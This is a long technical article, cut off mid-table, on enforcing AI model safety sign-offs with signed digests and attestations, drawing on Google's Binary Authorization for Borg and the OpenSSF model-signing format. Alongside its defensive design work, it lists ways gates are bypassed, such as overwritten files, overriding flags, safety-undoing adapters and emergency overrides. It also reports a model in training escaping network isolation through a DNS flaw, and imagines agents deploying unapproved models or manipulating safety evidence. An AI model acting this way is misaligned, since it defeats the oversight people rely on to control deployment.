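# Signed-artifact admission control for serving AI models in production

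## Why a sign-off can be skipped, and what a signed gate adds

Signed-artifact admission control is a security technique that prevents computers from starting an AI model unless they find a valid digital signature showing that the right people approved those exact files for that use. Without it, no technical mechanism connects a safety approval, which people agree on in meetings and write down in documents, to the files a machine loads. The approval is then effective only if the developer's staff remember it, respect it and type the correct file name.

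Most of the parts of a signed gate come from ordinary software security. For example, Google's Binary Authorization for Borg keeps unapproved programs from starting in its data centres. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, argues that developers can adapt a decade of such work to AI. Signing models is a newer practice. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of a model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

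### From the training run to the user

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a model as code paired with weights, the numbers set by training. In their outline, a developer trains the model and puts it in a model hub, a store for finished models, and someone later downloads it to answer real requests. In practice, more people handle it. In an invented example, a developer trains a chat model with 140 GB of files, and its reviewers approve one version, release 7, for a public API (the interface through which customers' programs call the model).

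In this invented case, the training job writes snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, to bulk storage. When training ends, an engineer copies the chosen checkpoint to a path in the model store ending in "release-7", as 28 files of 5 GB each plus a few small configuration files. An engineer on another team then edits a deployment file that contains this path and the number of copies to run. The cluster, a pool of machines managed by one scheduling program, finds machines with free AI chips and starts a serving process on each. That process downloads the files, reads them into the chips' memory and starts answering users.

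A sign-off is a decision, by people the developer has named, that the developer may use a model for a stated purpose. Here it took place outside the serving process. Evaluators wrote a report, the reviewers read it and agreed, and one of them closed a ticket with the word "approved". The serving process takes a file path as input and doesn't check the ticket. If the deployment file contains "release-7-candidate-3", an earlier checkpoint that nobody tested, instead of the approved model, the process still starts and users may not notice.

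Even the correct path gives little assurance that a model is the one that was approved, because anyone with write access to the store can replace the file at that path. Maruseac and colleagues point out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the deploying engineer has to trust that the path leads to the right model. They also note that nothing on public model hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. A private store has the same weakness unless its owner addresses it.

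### How three developers decide

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give a fair idea of the rules an automated gate would have to enforce.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle the deployment plans that depend on it. They rely on a Risk Report, which contains capability and alignment evaluations for each model in scope, a description of the safeguards, and an argument about whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If that argument relies heavily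 on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, must also approve it.

Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, but a public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets its own analysis. Internal models fall within scope if Anthropic uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if they could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models in an earlier report. When a model goes into internal use between two reports, Anthropic reviews the decision afterward, in the next report.

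Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reads a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, for models that cross a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report on what keeps that ability from causing severe harm. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework covers agents that only employees use if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Models at its top level, Critical, need safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at that level for the first time.

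OpenAI is rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company is moving towards more checkpoints before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before it moves from employees to the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

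Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels can be deployed externally only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This function bases its decision on a risk assessment and, at the higher levels, a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is tolerable. High-risk internal deployment needs the same approval when the danger is misalignment or automated AI research, but not when it is misuse. The governance section does not identify the function, and the newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin. However, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases.

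Under all three procedures, people approve a model together with a plan for its use, but the word "model" is imprecise. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no further safety measures when staff fine-tune or quantize (store the weights at lower precision) a model that was below the High threshold. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if new capabilities could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. These rules are sensible for people to apply, but they don't specify which bytes an approval covers, and a machine cannot enforce the approval until someone decides that.

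A developer could also leave enforcement to audits. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, and it gives staff channels for reporting breaches. The prospect of a review deters people, which may be enough for small lapses. But an audit is a poor remedy if an unapproved model has already spent months answering the public or working inside the company with access to its systems.

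### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest identifies a file without relying on its label. It is a short, fixed-length value computed from the file, and it changes if any byte changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit value, written as 64 characters, whether the input is five letters or 5 GB. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Some different files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests. But the best known practical way to find a second file that matches a given digest is to try candidates, which would take around 2^256 attempts.

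When a model has many files, engineers write a manifest that lists each file with its digest. The manifest is a small file with its own digest, so one value can identify all 140 GB. In the invented example, suppose release 7's manifest digest begins with 9c41.

A public-key signature ties a statement to whoever holds a private key. The signer keeps the private key sk secret, but anyone may have the matching public key pk. To sign a message m, the signer computes a signature s = Sign(sk, m). Anyone with pk can then run Verify(pk, m, s), which returns "true" if s came from exactly that message and the matching private key. Without sk, it is infeasible to produce a signature that passes for a new message. This suits a large cluster because every serving machine can hold the public key, and a thief who copies it from one of them still cannot sign anything.

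An attestation combines the two. It is a signed statement about an artifact that a digest identifies. Chaudhuri and colleagues define an artifact as any stored set of bits that goes into or comes out of a software process, including a model. Their white paper is mainly about provenance, a signed record of which inputs and which system produced an artifact. Provenance can establish that release 7 came out of the expected training system, but not that anyone judged it fit for public use. Recording that judgment takes an approval attestation. The one for release 7 would contain the digest 9c41…, the permitted use "public API", the approvers' identities and the date, all under the approvers' signatures.

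Admission control is a check that a cluster runs before starting a job, and it can refuse the job. Suppose an engineer asks the cluster to start release 7 behind the public API. The cluster finds the approval attestation for digest 9c41…, verifies its signatures against the public keys it accepts, checks that it permits the requested use, and starts the job. A colleague then quantizes the model to save money. The new files have a different manifest, whose digest begins e07b, and the cluster refuses to serve them because no attestation exists for that digest. The colleague can't reuse release 7's attestation because its digest doesn't match the new files, and editing the digest would invalidate the signature.

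At admission, the model's bytes may still be in storage, so the cluster is comparing a digest written in the request. Only the component that downloads or loads the files can compute their real digest, so a working gate also needs a data-path check there.

A valid signature is evidence that a particular key signed a particular statement, but not that the evaluations were any good. A gate will therefore admit an inadequately evaluated model as readily as a carefully evaluated one.

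### Whom the gate must constrain

The person most likely to skip a sign-off is probably an employee who is allowed to deploy models and is in a hurry because a launch is close and the last review is still open. The employee may also have simply pasted the wrong path. A clear refusal is enough to stop an honest mistake, but it is harder to stop hurried people from looking for the quickest way around an obstacle. There is some evidence of how they treat signing from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, which lets developers sign uploads with GPG keys, an older form of public-key cryptography. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few developers do so, and think the likely reasons are the work of managing keys and the slower uploads.

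A malicious insider has the same rights, knows how the gate works and has time to prepare. The white paper's example of a supply-chain attack is an engineer who quietly replaces a new operating system version with one that has a back door. Developers differ on how to handle this danger, partly because they are addressing different levels of AI capability. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against unauthorized modification of models and against insiders with maximal access, including the chief executive, though it does not promise to meet this recommendation unilaterally.

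The cluster cannot distinguish an outsider with stolen credentials from the employee who lost them. The outsider usually knows less about the systems than an insider but may have several people's passwords. That weakens any rule requiring two people to agree, unless approvers keep their signing keys where a stolen password does not give access to them.

An attacker who controls model storage can swap in a different model without permission to deploy, by replacing the files at an approved path and waiting for the next restart. Checking the files' digests as they load blocks this substitution. It does not prevent the attacker from deleting the files or restoring an older release that still has a valid approval.

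Automated agents with deployment rights may also skip a sign-off. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, OpenAI employees can give internally deployed models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. An agent told to speed up a slow service might switch it to a smaller, unapproved model just to finish the task. The same report describes an OpenAI model in training that used a flaw in a DNS configuration to get past network isolation on September 20, after which OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It seems prudent to treat an agent as an insider who may try every available route, and never to count its signature as an approval. Anthropic also worries that AI systems widely used inside a developer might manipulate the evidence people use to judge a model's safety, a risk that no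 gate addresses.

### Three conditions for enforceable sign-off

Against these actors a sign-off is enforceable only if three things hold:

1. Every route to serving runs the check.
2. Nobody who wants to deploy a model can approve it alone.
3. The signature covers what actually determines the model's behaviour.

Developers tend to serve models through more routes than the public API. Other routes may include an internal chat tool, overnight batch jobs, evaluation machines, a partner's cloud, or a workstation with enough chips to run the model. A check in the API team's deployment script covers only deployments made with that script, so anyone who starts the serving program directly bypasses it. The check therefore belongs in a layer that all routes share. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a related control, its "Control Room", which can stop further model output from research workloads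 within 35 seconds of a command. IT之家 reports that it sits in the inference infrastructure, the shared systems that run models, so each research task does not need its own shutdown mechanism.

Covering "every route" is difficult because reviewers need evaluation results before they can approve a model, and evaluators must run the model to get them. Some machines therefore have to load models that nobody has approved for release. The stages that OpenAI describes suggest using separate approvals for sandboxed research, employee use and public use, with each cluster accepting only the approvals for its own stage. The research approval could be nearly automatic, provided that research machines cannot serve customers. The developer would also have to choose a rule for the internal uses that its published framework leaves out.

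A gate can stop one person from approving a model alone, but some companies' written procedures are easier to turn into required signatures than others. At Anthropic two officers make the decision, so the gate would require both their signatures. OpenAI's leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a gate that followed that procedure would require the leadership's signature and only record the group's advice. Because a gate enforces whatever procedure a company has, it offers little protection against the leaders themselves unless someone independent of them, perhaps a board committee, holds one of the required keys.

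The rule has to extend to the gate's own controls. An administrator who can add a key to the accepted list, or switch the check off, can in effect approve any model alone. Developers already plan for shared control elsewhere. Anthropic's non-binding security plans from October 2024, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include multi-party authorization for access to model weights, provenance metadata for software packages, and binary authorization on every endpoint so that only approved software runs. These measures control who can access the weights and which programs can run. Checking that a particular model has a release approval would be a further step, though it could reuse much of the same machinery.

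A deployed model's behaviour depends not only on its weights but also on its configuration files, its system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), and safeguards that run outside the model. Anthropic's protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, for example, include classifier guards, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. In the invented example, release 7 without its classifiers has the same 140 GB of files and the same digest, but it is a different product from the one the reviewers approved. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model, can likewise call for a fresh review.

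So the attestation should cover the safeguards and settings as well as the weights, but the more it covers, the more often a routine edit will invalidate it. If correcting a typo in the system prompt requires two executives to sign again, staff will soon ask for the emergency override, the logged procedure for starting a job that the gate would block. A reasonable scope is probably whatever the evaluators held fixed during testing, because their results are weak evidence about a system in which those things have changed.

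## How Google's cluster refuses unapproved jobs

Google has used this kind of check for ordinary software for roughly a decade. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is built into Borg, the system that schedules jobs across Google's data centres, and a program that fails the check normally doesn't start. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that Google built BAB to guard against insiders. Members of a team know and trust one another, but as a company grows, so does the chance that an employee will tamper with code, or that an outsider will do so by taking over an employee's workstation. Google wanted to prevent any one person from changing production code without approval.

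BAB checks programs rather than model weights, but it is a useful precedent for a model gate because it works at a very large scale and Google has published a detailed description of it, last updated in May 2024. Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

### From a code change to a running job

Suppose the developer of release 7, the invented chat model, runs a cluster built like Google's. An engineer there wants to change the serving program, which loads the model and answers requests.

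A change begins with code review. Google keeps most of its source code in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author and the owners of the affected system must approve each change. Google reviews outside code less strictly. When it imports an open-source package, it verifies that the change is appropriate, but it often can't review everything the package's developers did.

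The next step is the build, which turns source code into a binary, the form that a machine can run. Google builds in a locked-down environment that engineers don't control, because if they could build the binary on their own laptops, nobody could tell whether it came from the reviewed code. For each build, the system signs a provenance record that lists the sources and dependencies used, the build parameters, and the digests of the output files. Google also had to isolate builds from one another, since a build can run arbitrary code and could otherwise interfere with another team's build or falsify the provenance.

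The build system then packs the binary into a container image, a package with the program and the files it needs. A job configuration names the image and sets the flags, the options that the program reads when it starts. Engineers normally rebuild and redeploy the whole image instead of repairing a container in place, so every change goes through the same build and deployment steps.

The job also needs a service identity, an account that belongs to the service rather than a person. Other services use this identity to determine which data the job may read. Only the employees who run the service, typically its site reliability engineers, can start or modify jobs under this identity.

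Finally, the request reaches Borg Prime, the central controller. Borg Prime also issues the certificates for Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), the protocol Google's services use to prove their identities to each other. Before it issues a certificate for the new job, it queries BAB, which compares the job with the policy for that service identity. If the job complies, Borg Prime issues the certificate and Borg starts the job. Otherwise, Borg Prime issues no certificate and the job doesn't start, even if the engineer who requested it is authorized to deploy that service.

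### Why approval is tied to identity

If the gate rejects a program, an engineer might try to run it somewhere else, such as on a spare machine that Borg doesn't manage. The program may run there, but without the certificate it can't prove that it is the service it claims to be, so a database that restricts user data to that service will deny it access.

In its first public account of BAB, in 2019, Google described this as a move from job identity to code identity. Under job identity, a database that gives a service access also exposes its data to every employee who can start jobs in the service's name, since any of them could run a program that copies the data. Under code identity, the service's name refers to specific reviewed code, and any change to that code requires new approval.

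The same design would suit a model. In the invented example, the API's front end could send customers' requests only to jobs that hold the certificate of the release 7 service, and the model store could send the 140 GB only to those jobs. An engineer who started an unapproved copy elsewhere would have no customers and no easy way to fetch the weights. The design gives less protection against someone who already has the weights and only wants to use the model privately, because that person doesn't need the other services.

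Google enforces its policies when code is deployed and when it accesses data, rather than when it is built, because the same code can run in several places under different rules. Separate approvals for research, employee use and public use could work the same way, with each service identity accepting only the approval for its own stage.

### What a policy requires

Every service on Borg must have a policy, which its owners write when they bring the service onto the cluster. The policy defines which code and configuration may run under the service's identity. Editing it counts as a code change, so an engineer who wants to loosen the rules needs a reviewer to agree. By default, a policy has three requirements:

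- Staff must be able to trace the container image back to readable source code through its provenance. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it to the main repository.
- The code must come from a defined location in the repository. Google says that submission there "generally implies" a code review, which is a little weaker than a guarantee.
- The configuration must go through the same review and submission as code, so nobody can change a flag alone at the moment of deployment.

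Owners can add further checks, such as one that the binary comes from tested code, an example given in Google's 2019 account. A developer could add a safety sign-off in the same way, by setting the public API's policy to require an approval attestation for the model as well as reviewed code for the program.

Service owners can also ask for a weaker policy. If a service has no access to sensitive data, its policy may require only traceable code or turn BAB off entirely. In rare cases, a service that does have such access can get an approved exception. Basing strictness on data access is reasonable for Google's purpose of protecting user data, but it would be the wrong test for a model gate, because a batch job could run an untested and dangerous model on invented prompts without touching any user data. A model gate would have to base its strictness on what the model can do and whom the job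 serves.

### Enforcement, opt-outs and emergencies

BAB blocks non-compliant jobs at deployment and, at least once a day, checks running jobs against the current policies. The jobs it looks for include those that started under an outdated policy or through the emergency procedure. This check matters for long-running services because a policy can change after a job is deployed.

When the daily check finds a problem, BAB notifies the service's owners, who are supposed to deal with it, but doesn't stop the job. That is probably enough for an outdated library. But a model whose approval the reviewers have withdrawn could keep answering users for up to a day before anyone heard about it, and then until its owners acted. The owners may also be the people who wanted the model running. A developer who copied this part of BAB would do well to notify the reviewers too.

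In rare cases, a service can opt out of the deployment-time block if its owners give an adequate justification. Its jobs then start without the check, but the daily comparison still covers them.

Engineers use the emergency procedure during outages, when they may need to run code that has not been reviewed or verifiably built. It is also how they deploy anything if BAB itself breaks down. The engineer sets an emergency flag on the request and writes a justification. BAB lets the job start, logs its details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the team that owns the service identity and Google's central security team.

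Google doesn't mention a second person who must agree before the job starts. A hurried engineer can apparently get an unreviewed program into production by typing a reason, and is restrained by knowing that a security team outside their own group will receive a record of it. This seems reasonable for a web service during an outage, because hours of downtime would do more harm than occasional abuse. It is less clearly reasonable for a model that reviewers have refused, since an hour of public access might be what they wanted to prevent. Google also gives no figures for emergency deployments, opt-outs or permissive policies, so it is hard to judge how much of Borg runs under full enforcement.

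### How Google introduced it

Google credits much of its success with BAB to practices its teams already shared. Most teams used the same repository, review process, build system and deployment system, so BAB could rely on all four without much visible change to anyone's work. A younger AI company's teams may share none of these. Google advises such companies to add one piece at a time, for instance by establishing formal code reviews before trying to enforce them at deployment. Until a company can give its services their own identities, it can protect its identity tokens by other means.

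Google began with a few service owners who saw an immediate benefit and volunteered. Only later did it make changes mandatory, with an accountable owner in each product team. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that Google made the secure route the default. Its build service now signs provenance automatically.

Lees and Chuvakin recall starting with a dry run, in which the system let everything through but recorded what it would have blocked. This exposed existing problems without breaking anything, but the operations team spent more time fixing violations than preventing them. For new projects, they now typically monitor briefly to check that the rules are right, then start enforcing them. Their article switches between BAB and Binary Authorization, a similar product Google sells to cloud customers, so some of these lessons may come from the product.

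### Where a model slips past

BAB's default policy covers a program and its configuration, but the serving program usually reads a model's weights as data after it starts. If engineers packed all 140 GB of release 7 into the container image, the image's digest would cover the weights too. In the invented example, the serving process instead downloads the files from a path, so BAB would cover at most the path.

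That would already help, because an engineer who changed the path to "release-7-candidate-3" would need a colleague to review the edit, and the colleague might notice the mistake. But the colleague is another engineer, and the default policy doesn't require anyone to check whether the safety reviewers approved that checkpoint. Someone who overwrote the files at the existing path would change neither the code nor the configuration, so the default checks would still pass, judging by Google's public description.

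Google's description of BAB lists the iterative development of machine-learning code among a few cases that don't suit human review before deployment. Presumably this is because a researcher may change an experiment many times a day and can't wait for a colleague each time. Google says that alternative controls compensate for the missing review, but doesn't identify them. The exception covers code and not weights, and the word "iterative" suggests research more than public serving. Even so, the exception could allow a carefully reviewed serving program to load a model that unreviewed code produced.

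Chaudhuri and colleagues described a partial remedy in April 2024. Google was "in the process of adopting" signed provenance for its models, in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public standard it had derived from BAB. The signed record would tie each model to the service account that trained it. Google could then check all its models against the expected signing keys and detect whether an insider had overwritten or changed a model's weights.

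In the invented example, this would catch a stranger's file at the release 7 path, because the training system's key would not have signed it. Candidate 3 would still pass, because the same training account produced both it and the approved model, so both would have valid provenance. Only an approval attestation would distinguish the two.

Trustworthy provenance is also harder to produce for a model than for a program. A program's build is usually short and scripted, and it can run in isolation. Training is long and expensive, often involves improvised steps across several systems, and sometimes lets engineers feed new data or code into a run already under way. Chaudhuri and colleagues were exploring whether Google could reconstruct part of a model's provenance from its logs of who read which data. These logs capture every file access, but it is often hard to tell which model an access belonged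 to.

### Whether Google now checks models as they load

By 2024 Google had some of the parts for a data-path check. Its internal catalogue gave every model version a unique identifier and recorded a SHA-256 digest for models, and many of Google's loading libraries could use the identifiers. In principle, a library could look up the digest, recompute it from the files it had just read, and refuse to load the model if the two differed. But Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the identifiers as a way to trace which jobs used which model, and do not mention libraries refusing to load one.

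In later statements, Google recommends such a check more clearly than it reports using one. In a post about open-source tools, Google (2023) said work was under way to build verification into the functions that save and load models. When version 1.0 of the model-signing library came out, Google (2025) advised developers to verify a model before any use, including when they select it for deployment, but building the library into machine-learning frameworks was still only planned. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, a model hub, in which the hub signs models on upload and verifies the signatures automatically. This protects people who download from the hub but doesn't involve a serving cluster.

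Google's *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes weights as an attractive target for malicious actors, who could alter them to put users at risk. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) credits Google's secure software development process with protecting the integrity of its own models, and links to the description of BAB. It also lists several further tools for customers, including one that blocks unsigned container images and another that uses checksums to validate stored files after copying. But its section on integrity doesn't describe a serving job that refuses weights without a valid signature.

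Google may well have such a check and keep it private, as companies often do with internal defences. But developers who want to follow its example have a detailed public design only for programs. For model files, they have mostly a statement of intent from 2024.

### What outsiders can verify

Nearly everything above about BAB is Google's own account. The best outside evidence comes from a review of Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models in the cloud on private data from people's phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) names BAB as part of the service's foundation. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review selected parts of the service, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on the review.

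*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) supports the central idea of tying credentials to approved software. In the service it describes, Borg Prime gives a server its signed token only after remote attestation, which means checking hardware-signed evidence of which software the server is running. The servers then trust each other on the basis of these tokens. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a malicious insider. Google as a whole could still defeat the protection by making Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens, and they regard that power as unavoidable. A model gate has the same limit if the company that wants to release the model also runs the controller.

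The consultants relied on Google for much of their evidence. They reviewed access rules that Google supplied, and said that checking whether those rules were complete and properly implemented would take significantly more work. They lacked the permissions to test one claim about crashes, so Google demonstrated it over a shared screen. They reviewed one service, not Borg in general, so their report doesn't show how widely Google enforces BAB or how often engineers override it.

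Before a Private AI Compute server handles traffic, Google publishes the digests of its application binaries in a public ledger. This makes it harder to swap in a different program unnoticed, but a published digest doesn't prove which program a server is running. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted to its systems could verify that. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

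Anderson and colleagues couldn't readily tell whether some binaries also relied on security-relevant configuration packages that Google's ledger didn't track, and they recommended including any such packages. Model weights raise the same problem on a larger scale because they determine most of what a serving program does. In its paper on the service, Google promises digests for binaries but doesn't mention weights, so an outsider who matched every published digest still wouldn't know which Gemini model had answered.

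## Fixing the exact files that were approved

A serving program's digest doesn't cover the weights it loads, so a model gate also needs digests for the weights and for several other things that affect what users see. Before anyone can sign an approval for release 7, the invented chat model, the developer has to decide which files and settings it consists of.

### What the approval has to cover

A developer can keep three signed records instead of one, so that routine edits do not void the whole approval. The model manifest covers the files in the model's directory. The configuration, a text file of a few kilobytes, contains the choices engineers make when they deploy the model. The signature on the container image covers the serving program and its libraries, as it would for any other software.

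| Part | Where to sign it | What can go wrong if nobody signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model manifest | Someone serves a checkpoint that nobody tested. |
| Model configuration, such as layer sizes and default sampling settings | Model manifest | The approved weights run with altered settings, such as a longer context than the evaluators tried. |
| Tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model reads | Model manifest | Altered entries change which words reach the model, so it may no longer recognize requests it should refuse. |
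| Chat template, which marks where each speaker's text begins and ends | Model manifest | An edit adds hidden instructions to every conversation, or drops the system prompt. |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model | Its own manifest, which the signed configuration pairs with the base model's | A comparatively tiny file undoes the safety training while every base file still matches. |
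| Quantized copy | Its own manifest, with its own approval | Users get a model whose behaviour nobody measured. |
| System prompt | Signed configuration | An engineer deletes a restriction that the evaluators relied on. |
| Safety classifiers | Their own manifests, which the signed configuration lists along with the thresholds | The API runs an outdated classifier, or one with a threshold so high that it blocks nothing. |
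| Serving code | Container signature | A modified program skips the classifiers, or skips the digest check itself. |
| Launch flags | Signed configuration | A flag points the approved program at another model or turns off a safeguard. |

Launch flags can override files that the manifest covers. Some serving programs accept a replacement chat template as a flag, and the signed template is then unused. Some can also quantize the weights while loading them, so the files on disk match the manifest but the model in memory isn't the one the evaluators tested. The signed configuration therefore has to list every flag the program may receive, and the gate has to reject any others.

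The system prompt often has parts that change with each conversation, such as the date or the customer's name. A developer can sign the fixed text with blanks for those parts, as long as nobody can put arbitrary instructions into a blank.

Adapters are harder to deal with. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that a verifier must check the base model, the adapter and the link between them, and that some services combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. A list of permitted model-adapter pairs in the signed configuration is enough for a handful of adapters, but not for a developer that lets thousands of customers train their own, because no review board could look at each one. That developer could approve the fine-tuning service and accept any adapter the service has signed, but the reviewers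 would then be vouching for a process rather than particular files.

Separate records also let someone combine approved parts in a way nobody approved. Suppose the developer has a second signed configuration for release 7, meant for research machines, with the classifiers turned off. Someone could deploy the approved weights with that configuration behind the public API, and every signature would be valid. To prevent this, the approval attestation has to list the digests of the manifest, the configuration and the container image together.

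### The OpenSSF format, from the inside out

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that a developer can use for the manifest. It puts the signature in a separate file next to the model, so nobody has to repackage the weights. One signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and even datasets. These examples are all files that travel with a model, so the developer will probably need its own format for the system prompt, the list of classifiers and the launch flags.

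An OMS signature has four layers, and the innermost is the manifest. The library that implements the format comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documents how the library builds the manifest. By default, the library computes one SHA-256 digest for each file, leaves out Git-related files, and stops with an error if it meets a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that points to another file. Stopping is a cautious default because a link can lead outside the model's directory to a file with a different owner.

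The library then puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. in-toto is an open framework for recording how people make and handle software. Its statements have a subject, which is the artifact concerned, and a predicate, which is the information about it. In OMS the predicate contains the hashing settings and the full list of files and digests. The subject is the model's name with a single root digest. To form the root, the library sorts the files by path, joins their digests end to end, and hashes the result:

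R = SHA-256(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the digest of the i-th file and ‖ means joining.

Published descriptions of the subject differ. The README reproduced in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the subjects as a list of file paths and digests. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a post in the project's issue tracker, ralphbean instead describes the subject as the model's root hash, which matches the library's code. The README's sentence is probably a leftover, because it also appears in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, which describes a pre-1.0 version of the format. An engineer who writes a gate from the README alone could look for file digests in the wrong place.

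The root in this formula depends on the files' digests and their order, but not on their names. If someone renames the chat template from "chat_template.jinja" to "chat_template.old", it keeps its place in the alphabetical order, so the root stays the same. But the serving program no longer finds a template and may fall back on a default. A full OMS verification catches the change because it also compares names, while a gate that compares only root digests misses it. This is easy to overlook because in-toto matches subjects purely by digest.

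Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, suggests that it is safer to pin the digest of the whole OMS statement, which also covers the names and the hashing settings. In the invented example, 9c41… is such a digest.

The third layer is a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement and its signature. The signature also covers a label for the content type, so nobody can pass off a signed message of one type as another.

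The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, a JSON file that adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or a reference to a public key. Sigstore's *model_signing* library first checks the signature, then extracts the signed manifest, hashes the files it has been given, and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. The package page still lists the library as alpha software, although the documentation promises a stable interface.

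Together, the four layers support only what the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) calls an integrity claim, in which an identified party attests that a model has a given digest. The sign-off needs a separate approval attestation that refers to the manifest.

### Release 7's manifest, and three changes to it

Suppose release 7 consists of 28 weight files in safetensors, a common file format for weights, and four small files. Its statement, shortened and with invented digests, would look like this:

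```
subject
  release-7                   5be2…
hashing settings
  SHA-256, one digest per file, no symbolic links
files
  chat_template.jinja         71fa…
  config.json                 c03d…
  generation_config.json      0b96…
  tokenizer.json              18be…
  weights-01.safetensors      a6e2…
  …
  weights-28.safetensors      f459…
```

Each SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, so the root 5be2… is the hash of only 1,024 bytes.

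Suppose an attacker or a failing disk changes one byte in weights-17. The signature on the statement is still valid, because the statement hasn't changed. But when the verifier hashes the files, the digest for weights-17 is completely different from the signed one, so the comparison fails. The gate can't report whether the change would have mattered, but it can report which file differs, which helps an engineer decide whether to download it again or call the security team.

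If someone copies "adapter.safetensors" into the directory, verification fails even though all 32 original digests still match, because the verifier finds 33 files and the signed list has 32. This strictness is useful because some loading programs pick up adapters or run code that they find in a model's directory. However, it can also make verification fail for users who changed the directory innocently. IBM's *Signature verification*, which covers its signed Granite models, tells users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any files before they run the check.

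This protection can be lost in two ways. First, an engineer might silence an error by adding a whole subdirectory to the list of paths to ignore, which lets an attacker put anything there. Sigstore intends that list for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or won't be distributed with it. Second, the verifier might hash only the files named in the signed statement, in which case it would not detect the adapter.

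The rule also affects where the developer keeps the approval. If reviewers sign the manifest's digest and then save their approval attestation in the model's directory, the extra file makes the model fail verification. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean proposes leaving such files out of the signed manifest. Storing approvals elsewhere may be simpler.

A quantized copy of release 7 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 would take up about 70 GB, perhaps in 14 files. Its tokenizer and chat template might still match the approved ones, but none of its weight files would. The new statement has the digest e07b…, which has no approval, so the copy fails the check.

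The verifier can't distinguish a careful conversion from a malicious replacement, because digests don't show how similar two files are. Reviewers could evaluate e07b… and approve it separately, or the developer could accept signed provenance showing that an approved tool produced it from 9c41… with stated settings. The second option would fit OpenAI's lighter rules for quantizing lower-risk models, but it assumes that quantization leaves the model's refusals intact. There is no settled standard for this. Sharif (2026), in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers quantization in a separate section from weight signing, but the draft was due to expire on October 2.

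### What hashing costs

A machine has to read every byte of the model to compute these digests, and this is expected to be the slowest part of signing and verifying, according to Sigstore's documentation. Kliukovkin measured how long this takes for KServe, an open-source platform that serves models on Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager. He has an interest in the result because he contributes to KServe and has proposed that it verify models as it downloads them, but he has published his data and test programs.

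He ran the tests on one rented cloud server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to about 125 MB per second. The server downloaded files from storage on the same local system, so internet delays did not affect the results. Most of each test file was random data, which is fair because hashing time depends on a file's size, not its contents.

| Median time | 14 GB | 140 GB |
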